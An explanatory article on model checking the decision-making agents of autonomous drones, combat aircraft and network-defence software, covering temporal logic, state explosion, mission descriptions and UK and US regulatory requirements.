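# Model checking of autonomous unmanned systems for battlefield, civil airspace and cyberspace missions

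## What a mission agent is and how a model checker examines it

An autonomous unmanned system is a vehicle or a piece of software that chooses some of its own actions, with no person aboard or at the controls. Unmanned aircraft, driverless ground vehicles, planetary rovers and programs that defend computer networks can all fit this definition. Each contains a program that decides what to do next in the mission, such as whether to taxi, divert, ask for permission or give up. Model checking is a way to examine that program before anyone relies on it. A model checker takes a description of everything the program could do and a rule the program must obey, then searches the description for a behaviour that breaks the rule. If such a behaviour exists, the tool prints it step by step.

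Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently developed model checking in the early 1980s. In *Model Checking* (2009), they recall that many colleagues doubted it could work well in practice. It has since become the usual choice for autonomous machines. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. They found model checking in 130 of them and theorem proving, an older alternative, in 18.

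### The mission agent and the flight control system

Engineers who build these systems increasingly separate high-level decisions from flight control. The mission agent, also called a rational agent, a cognitive agent or an executive, is the program that makes the high-level decisions, such as when to taxi, what to tell air traffic control and where to go. The flight control system carries out those decisions by working out how far to move each control surface and how hard to run the engines. Military buyers have begun to make a similar distinction. *USAF’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (Host, 2026) describes how the US Air Force buys the hardware and software of its new autonomous combat aircraft separately so that it can upgrade them quickly, and *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software* (Singsit, 2026) reported contracts for both in June.

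Fairly little information passes between the two layers. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, built a simulated unmanned aircraft with this design. Their agent issues an action such as `turnToHeading(0)`, and the heading control turns the aircraft until it points north, so the agent never has to handle rudder angles. In the other direction, a sensor might report another aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8 degrees, at 161.3 knots. The agent can store those numbers exactly, round them to 540, 220 and 160, or keep only the fact that its separation from the other aircraft is safe. It also controls when information arrives by polling its subsystems (radio, detect-and-avoid sensor, fuel, navigation and so on) one at a time, which prevents them from overwhelming it and reduces the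 combinations of circumstances that can arise inside it.

A model checker has to cover all those combinations, so the thin interface between the agent and the control layer is very useful. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013) that an agent rarely bases a decision on a sensor's exact value. Instead, the control layer raises an alert, which is either on or off, when the value crosses a threshold. The agent's choices are therefore discrete even though the underlying physics is continuous. Fisher and colleagues propose model checking for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control, and trials in real surroundings for the hardware.

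The older alternative models the whole system as one hybrid automaton, a machine in which each state carries equations of motion as well as conditions for jumping to another state. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that checking such machines scales badly as the decision logic grows, and that it is hard to extract the reason for any given decision from them. They acknowledge that their own approach can show only that the agent never believes something bad is happening, which is weaker than showing that nothing bad ever happens. Such a result covers the agent's decisions but not their effects, so an agent with a broken altimeter can pass every check and still fly into a hill.

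### Two ways to write a mission agent

Many mission agents are belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Webster and colleagues call the scheme metaphorical. They value it because people find it natural to program in and because it keeps the reasons for each decision explicit, which helps with certification, a regulator's formal acceptance of a system.

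A BDI programmer supplies some initial beliefs and goals and a stock of plans. In Gwendolen, a BDI language that runs on top of Java, a plan consists of a triggering event, a guard and a list of deeds. Here is a short one from the simulated aircraft:

`+!missionComplete : {B flightPhase(unknown), ¬B connectionOk} <- send(env, connect)`

The event, left of the colon, is the arrival of a new goal, to complete the mission. The guard, in braces, uses B for "believes" and ¬ for "not". It requires the agent to believe that its flight phase is unknown and to have no belief that its connection is working. If the guard is true when the goal arrives, the agent sends a "connect" message to its environment. Because the ¬ comes before the B, the agent does not have to believe that the connection is down, and an agent that has received no information at all passes this guard.

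The other family of programs uses Soar, a cognitive architecture: a fixed structure of memories and decision steps, modelled on human thought, in which programmers write agents as rules. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that a Soar rule is not itself an action. It contributes a piece of knowledge towards choosing or carrying out an operator, which is Soar's name for something the agent could do. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, wrote a Soar copilot for an air taxi, and one of its rules comes down to this:

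- *If* the current state is "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical and the throttle reads below 0.9,
- *then* propose the operator "takeoff".

The rule only proposes an operator. Soar runs in a cycle that begins by copying sensor data into working memory, which represents the agent's current situation. All rules whose conditions match then fire in parallel. Some propose operators, and others add preferences such as "A is better than B" or "reject C". If the throttle reading rises to 0.9 during this phase, the takeoff rule stops matching and Soar withdraws the proposal. Once no more rules fire or retract, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules then apply that operator, and the cycle ends when Soar sends any commands to the motors.

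Sometimes the procedure cannot choose an operator, because no rule has proposed one or because the preferences leave a tie. Sometimes it selects one that no rule can apply. Soar treats each of these cases as an impasse and opens a substate, a workspace in which the agent reasons about the difficulty using the same cycle. A Gwendolen plan keeps a condition and its deeds together, whereas a Soar agent spreads the same decision over several independent rules. Working out how those rules combine is tedious by hand but well suited to a search program.

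### A five-phase aircraft, checked by hand

A simple model of an aircraft might have one variable for its phase (ramp, taxi, take-off, cruise or landing) and one yes/no variable for whether the agent holds a clearance to taxi. A state gives every variable a value, so this model has 5 × 2 = 10 conceivable states. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another.

Each state has the form phase/clearance. The mission starts at ramp/no, where the aircraft may keep waiting or the tower may grant clearance, which leads to ramp/yes. The aircraft then moves to taxi/yes and on to take-off/no, because the clearance to taxi lapses when it enters the runway. It then goes through cruise/no, which can last any number of steps, and landing/no before returning to ramp/no. The model is crude and treats the taxi back to the ramp as part of the landing phase.

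The rule needs a precise form as well. Temporal logic supplies one: it is ordinary logic with extra operators for statements about sequences of states. "Always, taxiing implies clearance" becomes

`G (taxi → clearance)`

where G, for "globally", means now and at every later moment. (Some authors draw it as a box, □.) Engineers call such a formula a property. The part in brackets is false in exactly one of the ten states, taxi/no.

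The checker starts at ramp/no, tests the bracketed part there, lists the states that one transition can reach, tests those, and repeats. It records the states it has visited so that loops in the model do not make the search run forever. After six states, every transition leads to a state already visited, so the search ends. The checker has not reached taxi/no, so the property holds for every mission the model allows, however long.

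Now suppose that a programmer adds a rule for abandoned take-offs: if something goes wrong on the runway, return to taxiing. It sounds sensible. It also adds a transition from take-off/no to taxi/no, and the next run of the checker ends with a counterexample, the sequence of states that breaks the property:

| Step | Phase | Clearance | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ramp | no | The mission starts |
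| 2 | ramp | yes | The tower grants clearance |
| 3 | taxi | yes | The aircraft taxies out |
| 4 | take-off | no | The aircraft enters the runway and the clearance lapses |
| 5 | taxi | no | The agent abandons the take-off and taxies without clearance |

The first four steps are routine, so the programmer knows to look at the fifth. One repair is to make the aircraft stay where it is until the tower grants a new clearance (take-off/yes), then taxi. The repaired model has seven reachable states and satisfies the property again. Clarke considers it "impossible to overestimate" the importance of counterexamples and says some people use model checking only to find them.

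The search can also run backwards. It starts with the set of bad states, here just taxi/no, adds every state that has a transition into the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. In the faulty model, the set grows to include take-off/no, then taxi/yes, ramp/yes and ramp/no. The set now contains the starting state, so a mission can reach a bad state.

In this example, a person wrote the model. Program model checkers skip that step and explore the branches of the real program as it runs. This removes the risk that the model and program differ, but it is slower. According to Webster and colleagues, ordinary model checking takes seconds, while program checking takes anywhere from minutes to days.

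### Eventually, until and next

Three more operators complete the basic vocabulary. `F p`, "eventually p", means that p holds now or at some later moment; F is sometimes written ◇. `X p`, "next p", means that p holds in the next state. `p U q`, "p until q", means that p holds until q does, and that q eventually holds.

In the repaired model, `G ((ramp ∧ clearance) → X taxi)` is true, where ∧ means "and". This means that an aircraft with clearance at the ramp always starts to taxi at the next step. The formula `F cruise`, "the aircraft eventually cruises", is false. The checker returns a trace that stays at ramp/no for ever, because nothing in the model requires the tower to answer. If an engineer adds the assumption that the tower always answers eventually, the checker finds another endless trace, in which the aircraft abandons every take-off. The formula `(¬taxi) U clearance`, a natural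 way to write "do not taxi until cleared", is also false. No aircraft taxies without permission, but the "until" operator `U` also requires clearance to arrive eventually.

"Always, taxiing implies clearance" is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad happens. "The aircraft eventually cruises" is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A finite trace, like the five steps in the table, is enough to show that a safety property fails. To show that a liveness property fails, the checker has to produce a path that ends in a loop, because after any finite trace the good thing might still happen. Usage varies between authors. Webster and colleagues call `F good` (something good eventually happens) a reachability property and keep "liveness" for `G F good` (something good keeps happening).

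All these formulas are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), where a formula must hold on every possible path. LTL cannot express that a path merely exists. An engineer who wants to state that "wherever the aircraft is, some way back to the ramp remains open" needs a branching logic such as computation tree logic (CTL), which has separate symbols for "on all futures" and "on some future". That statement is true in the repaired model, even though an aircraft may cruise forever and never return.

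### State explosion

The aircraft above has only ten states, but each additional yes/no variable doubles the count. Twenty such variables give 1,048,576 states, and 30 give 1,073,741,824. Numerical variables increase the count faster. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) uses the control logic of a microwave oven as a teaching example, in which two counters that run from 0 to 639 raise the number of reachable states to 9.8 million. Adding components also multiplies the count, because n components with m states each can have mⁿ joint states. Ten copies of the aircraft can therefore have ten billion joint states.

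This growth is state explosion, which Clarke calls the major problem in model checking. For CTL, search time grows only in proportion to the number of states, so the problem is how many states there are. In 2009 Emerson estimated that a checker that stores states one by one could handle around a million. Computers have far more memory now, but agent models easily gain variables, and ten extra yes/no variables multiply the memory needed by about a thousand.

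Most of the research since the 1980s has gone into ways around this.

- Abstraction drops detail that the property does not need, as the belief "separation is safe" drops a distance, a heading and a speed. With a sound abstraction, an "always" property that holds on the small model also holds on the full one, though a counterexample may be an artefact of the missing detail, and someone has to replay it on the full model.
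- Symbolic search handles whole sets of states as formulas, so that "clearance = no" stands for half of the example at a stroke. It took checkers past 10²⁰ states, and later past 10¹²⁰ in favourable cases.
- Bounded checking looks only for counterexamples up to a fixed length. In one circuit with 9,510 memory elements it found a 37-step bug in 69 seconds, but finding nothing leaves the question open.
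- Component-wise checking shows that each part keeps a guarantee provided that its inputs meet stated assumptions, and then combines the guarantees. Sifakis was sceptical of this as a general method, since working out the assumptions can cost as much as checking the whole system at once.

### Testing, simulation and proof

Testing runs the real program on chosen inputs. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". For example, a tester who flies a hundred normal missions never triggers the abandoned take-off.

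Miller and colleagues report a direct comparison of model checking and testing, paid for by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Two teams worked from the same requirements for the flight control software of a Lockheed Martin unmanned aircraft. The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors in the logic that manages redundant equipment, while the testing team found none. Miller and colleagues say that the testing was not comprehensive, so the result overstates the advantage of model checking. None of the 12 errors was an emergency. Lockheed Martin rated six of them below the level that can affect the safety of flight. Of the others, two led to changed requirements, one was redundant and three concerned features that the developers had not yet built. The kind of error is better evidence for model checking than the count, because many of the errors involved intermittent faults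 or several failures at nearly the same moment, and a tester would have to think of the combination in order to provoke it.

The equipment logic also suited model checking because it consisted almost entirely of yes/no values and short lists of options. The software that computes commands for the control surfaces uses a lot of floating-point arithmetic, so when the same group checked it, they had to convert the numbers to integers and lose precision. They still found five errors, but model checking could no longer prove that there were no others. This is the practical reason to model check the mission agent and use other methods for the continuous control.

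In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues at NASA tried a more controlled comparison on an actual mission agent, the executive of a prototype Mars rover. They reinserted real bugs from the developers' records into three successive versions of the program and had separate teams look for them using conventional testing, model checking, static analysis (which examines code without running it) or runtime analysis (which looks for signs of trouble in a single run). The results supported their belief that the advanced tools can outperform testing on concurrency errors, which depend on the order in which parallel parts of a program run. The experiment was hard to set up, and they do not generalise from it.

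Simulation places the agent in a computed world with wind, inertia and other traffic. It can show whether a correct decision works physically, which checking the agent alone does not test. But each run covers only one scenario. Brat and colleagues note that NASA used to rely on simulating normal and slightly abnormal flights, and that highly autonomous software has far too many possible scenarios for this approach to cover much.

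Deductive proof uses rules of inference to derive the property from a logical description of the program. It can cover infinitely many states, or a team of any size, where a plain search would never finish. Emerson recalls that early proofs, built by hand, were tedious and too hard to construct for large programs. A failed proof attempt also gave little help in finding the bug. Azaiez and colleagues say theorem proving is becoming more common again in robotics, and they suspect state explosion is the reason. Deductive proof also combines well with model checking. For the control-surface software, Miller and colleagues checked the smallest components automatically and joined the results with handwritten proofs.

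All these comparisons take the list of properties as given. Testers have objective measures of how much of a program their tests have covered, but Miller and colleagues knew of no comparable measure for properties. In their experience, checking even a few properties finds errors and checking more finds further errors, but nobody can tell from the results when the list is long enough.

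## Describing the mission: battlefield, civil airspace and cyberspace

Before anyone writes properties as formulas, someone has to describe the mission: what the agent is supposed to achieve, which actions it may take, who can overrule it, what it can sense, who or what works against it, and how quickly it must decide. The five-phase aircraft needed very little of this because it always knew whether it had clearance, nobody tried to deceive it, and its steps had no duration.

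Most of the agents described here have run only in simulation. "Tested" means trials with real equipment or on a dedicated exercise network, and "in service" means routine use.

### Battlefield missions

Much of the early work on mission agents was done because large military exercises need more pilots than there are people to play them. TacAir-Soar is a program, written as Soar rules, that acts as a pilot. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it could fly most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. In the Synthetic Theater of War exercise of 1997, it flew every simulated US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. The program was in service as simulation software at a naval air station and an Air Force laboratory.

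Perceiving the world was easier for these simulated pilots than for a real aircraft, because the simulator supplied the altitude as a number and they had no altimeter to read. An early version of the pilot could send back 26 kinds of command, such as a new heading or a missile launch. A briefing before each flight specified the mission, including whether the pilot was a leader or a wingman. The opponent was harder to specify. In an earlier exercise, in November 1994, surface-to-air missile batteries that the developers had not known about shot down some of the pilots. Model checking the pilots' rules would not have predicted this unless the model had included missile batteries.

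Other Soar projects added a chain of command. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*, by Hill, Chen and colleagues, describes a simulated company of attack helicopters in which a command agent plans for the whole company and the pilot agents coordinate among themselves. *Using Intelligent Agents to Control Teams of Robotic or Simulated Entities* (Wood and Zaientz, 2004) describes a simulation in which a company of soldiers and robots breaches a walled compound, and Soar agents turn a human commander's plan into orders for individual machines.

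When the plan calls for a drone to watch a location, it names the location and the type of sensor. A tasking agent looks up which drones are free and carry that sensor, then picks one. A coordinating agent sends the drone its movement commands, and a monitoring agent passes the drone's reports back. If the drone cannot finish the job, the tasking agent assigns another or tells the commander that the plan has a problem.

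During the mission, the prototype could also issue changes to the rules of engagement, which state when units may fire. A property such as "The robots never fire without permission" therefore has to refer to the rules in force at the moment of firing, so the model needs a variable for them. Wood and Zaientz describe their prototype's tactical reasoning as very limited, but they conclude from building it that engineers cannot design agents separately and rely on acceptable behaviour to emerge, and that they need a rigorous definition of "authority, permission, obligation, and jointly-held goals".

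#### A reconnaissance mission in detail

In *OpCog*, Reichel, Hochgeschwender and Voos (2008) describe a mission more fully. A team of military drones searches for air-defence missiles, and each drone carries either a radar or a camera-like electro-optical sensor. Both sensors can detect a target, but only the radar can fix its exact position and only the electro-optical sensor can identify it. They built the mission agents on the BDI scheme and ran them in simulation.

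The mission has two phases. In the coarse phase, the drones form a team, divide the area into sectors and search them individually. In the fine phase, they form subteams with at least one sensor of each kind, share out the detected targets and plan routes that reduce the threat to themselves. They send each result to the rest of the team and to the operator on the ground, so that a drone's data is kept even if the drone is lost.

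Reichel and colleagues arrange the goals in a hierarchy and connect them with two relations. BEFORE means that the agent must achieve one goal once before it pursues another. For example, it must build a team before it maintains one. ALWAYS means that a goal must stay achieved while the agent pursues another, so the team has to hold together during reconnaissance. If the enemy destroys a drone, the others must rebuild the team before they continue.

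The ALWAYS relation has the same shape as the taxi rule:

`G (reconnaissance → teamIntact)`

The modeller must still decide what `teamIntact` means. If it describes the real team, the property fails the first time the enemy destroys a drone, because the survivors cannot know immediately. If it describes what the agent believes, the property can hold, but it permits reconnaissance with an incomplete team until the agent learns of the loss. A useful description would also limit that delay.

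The mission's goal is to classify and locate all targets in the area, but the drones are not told how many there are. An agent can therefore establish only that it has dealt with every target the team has detected. A checker could prove this property even if the team had missed a missile battery in the area.

The rule for ending the mission is also difficult to specify. The drones should disband once they have succeeded or can no longer succeed. Suppose a team has two radar drones and one camera drone, and the camera drone goes silent. If the enemy has shot it down, the team can no longer classify anything and should stop, but if a hill is blocking its radio, the mission could still succeed. The description has to state how long the silence must last before the others treat the drone as lost.

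A drone operator watched the test cases, and the simulated team generally followed the requirements. Larger scenarios were hard to evaluate because the team's combined behaviour was complex. Automatic search is attractive for these larger scenarios, but they are also the most prone to state explosion.

#### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, raise these questions in practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the first order, in June 2026, was for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Three companies (Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace) received production options for the mission software. Trevithick's (2026) *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* reports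 that by September the plan had grown to at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

These aircraft have been tested but are not yet in service. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) notes that Anduril's first production aircraft will be used for more testing and validation before they go to operational units. In December, Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) reported that General Atomics' aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile in an Air Force test. The launch provides evidence about the aircraft and its weapon bay, but little about how mission software would decide whether to fire.

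*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* sets out the U.S. Air Force's policy of buying software and aircraft separately, which adds to the work of model checking. If all three companies' software can run on both aircraft, there are six combinations to check, and each update produces a new program. A mission description therefore has to state permitted actions in terms that do not depend on one airframe or one supplier's code.

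The override may be the hardest part to write. "The pilot of the crewed fighter can always cancel an attack" is false whenever the uncrewed aircraft is out of radio contact. An engineer could replace it with "the aircraft never launches a weapon unless its link to the pilot is working". The program can satisfy this rule, but an enemy with a jammer can then prevent every launch. The commander has to decide whether that is acceptable, since a model checker can only show the consequences of each choice.

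### Civil airspace missions

Civil missions usually have a less hostile setting and much more traffic. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 47 experts discussed what non-military drones could do by 2035. The missions include inspecting bridges and power lines, delivering medical supplies, spotting wildfires and responding to emergencies. These are mostly goals, though companies already fly inspection and delivery drones on a smaller scale. The report cites a US aviation regulator's projection of 2.6 million commercial drones by 2035, three times the present number.

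Inspection is perhaps the easiest of these missions to describe. The report envisages fleets that continuously monitor 615,000 US bridges and 5.5 million miles of power lines, which people now inspect once every several years. In one of its less ambitious scenarios, drones follow set routes between checkpoints while human operators monitor thousands of operations an hour, ready to step in when a drone approaches a verified safety boundary. The goal, the route and the operators' right to override are clear, but the time they have to respond is less so. An operator who watched 1,000 operations an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each, so the description must also specify what the drone does until someone responds.

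The workshop's target for medical deliveries to rural hospitals and disaster zones is 99.9% reliability. One delivery in a thousand may fail, so the property "every package eventually arrives" is too strong. The mission description has to separate goals that allow a failure rate from rules that do not, such as staying out of closed airspace. Plain temporal logic suits the rules, but checking the failure rate requires probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a property holds.

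A search-and-rescue drone has much the same problem as the military reconnaissance team, because it cannot know how many people are missing in the area. "Searched" could mean that the drone's camera has covered every square of a map from below a stated height, which an agent can establish. Sensor trials have to determine whether a camera at that height would detect a person under trees.

The Soar copilot for an air taxi, a research prototype by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, is a borderline case because it works with a human pilot. Its mission description depends heavily on who has authority. If the copilot's rules select "takeoff" while the pilot is pulling the throttle back, the description has to state whose action takes effect, whether the copilot may try again, and whether anything, such as an imminent collision, changes the answer.

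All these aircraft share the sky with others that are not hostile but could still collide with them. The report calls for a demonstration with 1,000 drones by 2028. A thousand drones form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might come too close. Many of the drones would also rely on learned models, which may respond differently to the same input. Butler and colleagues give the example of a delivery fleet in a thunderstorm and say that techniques for proving its collective behaviour safe do not yet exist at scale.

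Drones in civil airspace also face adversaries. The report warns that drones without good security are vulnerable to jamming, which blocks signals, and spoofing, which supplies false ones. A jammed drone may detect that it has lost its position, but a spoofed drone, like the agent with the broken altimeter, may rely on false data without detecting the error.

### Cyberspace missions

A network mission has no vehicle. *Modeling and Integrating Cognitive Agents Within the Emerging Cyber Domain* (Jones, O'Grady and colleagues, 2015) describes Soar agents that play attackers and defenders, so that trainees can practise against an opponent who reacts. Human players are expensive and cannot repeat an exercise exactly. The agents were tested only for training, first on a simulated network and then on the Michigan Cyber Range, an exercise network where they could use real tools such as the scanner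 Nmap.

Existing defences already automated individual tasks such as filtering traffic. Jones and colleagues point out that such tools respond to an attacker's tools but not to the person who chooses them. An attack can run for weeks or months through a sequence called the kill chain, in which the attacker studies the target, breaks in, installs a back door and finally steals or damages something. Jones and colleagues intended their agents to reason about that whole sequence.

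A human supervisor gives each agent a high-level goal, such as disrupting operations. The agent breaks this goal into smaller ones, such as gaining a presence on a machine, and then into actions, such as scanning the machine or sending it a malicious file. The agent's memory links each action to its possible effects, and the agent uses these links to build a plan and to change it when something fails. It adopts a goal only if it knows an action that could achieve it.

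The defender has a less definite task. It compares network activity with a normal baseline and tries to determine whether any difference is hostile. Ordinary users make this difficult because their behaviour varies unpredictably and often creates the weaknesses that attackers exploit. For example, an accountant who downloads ten years of records at midnight may be stealing them or working to meet a tax deadline. A mission description has to specify what the defender may do while the intent is uncertain. The defender might be allowed to record the activity, slow it down or ask a supervisor, but not to lock the account.

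One episode shows why the defender's goal needs careful wording. The attacking agent tried to disable a service by flooding it with traffic from many machines. When the defence blocked the addresses sending the traffic, the attacker learned that flooding could also disrupt a channel to the service by triggering the block. A defender could satisfy the goal "always block an attacking address" and still cut off legitimate users. "Users can always reach the service" is closer to what the owner wants, though it is harder to guarantee.

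The episode also complicates checking because the attacker had changed its knowledge. Soar can turn the results of its reasoning into new rules, and agents can share what they learn. A proof about the rules in place at the start of an exercise does not cover rules that an agent adds later. Engineers can switch learning off, restrict what it may change or repeat the check after each change, and the mission description should specify which of these they chose.

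These agents were early versions, with fairly simple logic for choosing actions and incomplete knowledge of how to attack or defend a computer. The main evaluation was still to come. Although the work is good evidence that a mission agent can operate on a realistic network, it is weak evidence that the agent would defend the network well.

Jones and colleagues also disagree with Reichel and colleagues about how to write such agents. Reichel's group rejected Soar for its complex syntax, inflexible structure, missing tools and poor support for teams, and chose BDI partly because it is straightforward in theory. Jones's group argues that people may not readily understand explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and that Soar has a long record of working with people. Several members of Jones's group worked for Soar Technology, which builds Soar agents. Neither group tested which kind of agent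 people understand better. The choice matters less for the mission description, because both kinds of agent need the same six answers.

### How the three domains differ for a model checker

| | Battlefield | Civil airspace | Computer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The commander's plan, which may change during the mission | A safe flight and a completed job, sometimes with a permitted failure rate | Services that keep working for legitimate users |
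| Permitted actions | Rules of engagement, which may also change | Published flight rules and the operator's own limits | The tools and access rights that the owner grants |
| Override | A commander or a crewed aircraft, while the link works | A remote operator, air traffic control or a pilot on board | A supervisor, who may be too slow to stop a single action |
| Sensing | Radar, cameras and reports from teammates | Position, nearby traffic, weather and equipment alerts | Logs, connections and scans, any of which may be out of date |
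| Opposition | An armed enemy who hides, jams and shoots | Weather, faults and other traffic, with occasional jamming or spoofing | Attackers who change tactics, and users who make mistakes |
| Decision time | Fractions of a second in air combat, longer for planning | Seconds near other aircraft, minutes for a diversion | Milliseconds for some events, within attacks that last months |

Civil work has an advantage because regulators publish the rules, so an engineer can go through the rulebook and record which rules have a formula. This partly solves the problem that Miller and colleagues raised, that nobody can tell when a list of properties is long enough. However, a rulebook written for human pilots leaves out things that pilots are assumed to do, and a program may not do them.

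A model of a battlefield mission has to include an enemy. A model checker helps here because it tries every enemy move the model allows, including moves a tester might not think of, but it cannot try moves the model leaves out, such as fire from an unknown missile battery. Unreliable communications make the search larger. If each of ten messages may arrive or be lost, there are 1,024 possible combinations, before counting delays or changes of order.

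An enemy also affects which properties can hold. A drone team may need to assume that its radio link eventually returns, just as the aircraft in the taxi example can be sure of cruising only if the tower eventually answers. The assumption about the radio link is much less safe, because controllers try to answer, while an enemy may jam the link deliberately. Safety properties such as "never fire without a working link" do not need this assumption, so it is usually better to begin with them.

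In a network, the time between observations is the main difficulty. Another aircraft flying at 160 knots travels about 270 feet in a second, so if the agent observes it once a second, an engineer can calculate how far it could have moved between observations and leave a margin. No such limit applies to a computer account, which can go from ordinary user to administrator in one step. A defender may find a server clean, then reconnect it to the network just after an attacker has broken in.

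The engineer can let the model's network change in any way between two observations. A safety property that holds under this assumption holds against every attack that the model's variables can represent, but the checker will probably return many counterexamples that no real attacker could carry out. Alternatively, the engineer can list the attacker's possible moves. This makes the counterexamples more realistic, but the result does not cover moves missing from the list, including any invented later.

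## Stating what must be shown before the system is trusted

A mission description defines what an agent is supposed to do, but not how much evidence a commander or airport operator should demand before relying on the agent. Someone has to state what the developers must show, precisely enough that they could fail to show it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. A system is trustworthy if that reliance is warranted for the task and conditions. Either can exist without the other. A remote pilot may switch off a trustworthy collision-avoidance function after three false alarms, or leave a faulty one running because it has not yet failed.

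Formal analysis provides evidence about a system's trustworthiness. If a model checker proves that an agent never taxies without clearance, the result holds whether or not anyone believes it. The result affects trust only when someone learns of it, and that person may infer too much. An operator who hears that the software is "formally verified" and assumes this covers the altimeter trusts the aircraft more than the evidence allows. Trials with people are needed to test whether they rely on a system to the right degree.

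Trustworthiness also depends on the task. An agent that can be trusted to inspect a bridge in daylight may not be trustworthy enough to deliver blood in a storm, so whoever is responsible for each use has to set the requirements. Official bodies have already written some requirements for civil aircraft and weapons.

### The civil starting point

The main British guidance is the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024), better known as CAP 722, which contains three broad demands.

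- An unmanned aircraft must meet at least the same safety and operational standards as a manned aircraft doing the same type of operation in the same airspace.
- An autonomous one must show an "equivalent level of compliance" with the rules and procedures for manned aircraft.
- It must "work seamlessly with" air traffic management and other airspace users.

The third demand used to be worded differently. In the sixth edition of *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015), the authority expected autonomous operation to be "transparent" to the same people, a word researchers still use. It means that others need not notice any difference, not that they can see inside the software. The substance has hardly changed, since in both editions a controller should not have to do anything different for an unmanned aircraft or apply different rules to it.

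CAP 722 is guidance that summarises the law. The Civil Aviation Authority (2024) lists the version of 16 April 2024 as current, but the law has changed since then. In *Updates to Unmanned Aircraft Regulations* (2025), the Authority announced new drone laws from 1 January 2026 and said it would update its policy documents to match. Its *List of Revisions* (2026) records changes to the underlying regulation in December 2025 and January 2026. An engineer who takes requirements from CAP 722 should therefore check them against the amended regulation.

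The demand for equal safety is the hardest of the three to check because it concerns a rate of accidents. In 2015 the Civil Aviation Authority gave one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours as the acceptable rate for large fixed-wing passenger aircraft, and noted a debate about whether such targets suit unmanned aircraft. Flight trials alone could hardly establish a rate that low, because a developer would need about 30 million hours without a fatal accident to be 95% confident of it. That would take 100 aircraft flying day and night about 34 years. Model checking the agent does not produce an accident rate either, though it can remove some causes of accidents.

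Compliance with the published rules is much better suited to model checking, partly because the Civil Aviation Authority defines "must", "should" and "may". A "must" rule is mandatory, so it can become a property with no exceptions. A "should" rule is a strong obligation that a person may depart from with a clear justification, so the property needs a list of acceptable justifications. A "may" rule leaves the matter open, so there is usually nothing to check.

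To work seamlessly with controllers, an autonomous aircraft has to follow their instructions in the same way and within the same timeframe as a manned aircraft's pilot would, but CAP 722 gives no figure in seconds. Seamless working can also involve perception, since a controller may ask a pilot to confirm that another aircraft is in sight. The 2015 edition applied this to unmanned aircraft unchanged. The current edition calls for confirmation that the aircraft has detected the other "in an equivalent manner", so someone has to decide what a radar return or radio signal must contain to count as detecting the other aircraft in this way.

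The authority also requires every unmanned aircraft system to be deterministic, always responding the same way to the same data. It concludes that no current system is autonomous in the dictionary sense of being free from external control. In its terms, a Gwendolen agent that picks from a fixed set of plans would count as a "high authority automated system". The difference is mostly in vocabulary, but determinism helps a model checker because, if the agent's response to each input is fixed, all the branching in the search comes from its surroundings, and an engineer can replay any counterexample exactly. No regulation specifically forbids non-deterministic systems, though the authority expects them to raise safety questions that developers would have to settle first.

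### The military starting point

The US Department of Defense sets its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not oblige a person to approve every shot. The department has left "appropriate" open because the right level differs between, say, a gun that defends a ship against missiles and an aircraft that hunts for vehicles, so no model checker could test the requirement as written.

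Other parts of the directive are closer to properties. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A checker can search for a state in which the agent believes it has left the permitted area but continues the engagement without further operator input.

The department also requires verification of hardware and software, and realistic tests against opponents who adapt. After the software is changed, testers must identify any new operating states and changed transitions between states. A model checker can do this for the agent's decisions by listing the reachable states before and after the change. In the five-phase aircraft, the rule for abandoned take-offs added one new state, taxiing without clearance, which was the fault.

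The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities, so the owners of unarmed reconnaissance drones and of agents that defend networks have to write their own requirements.

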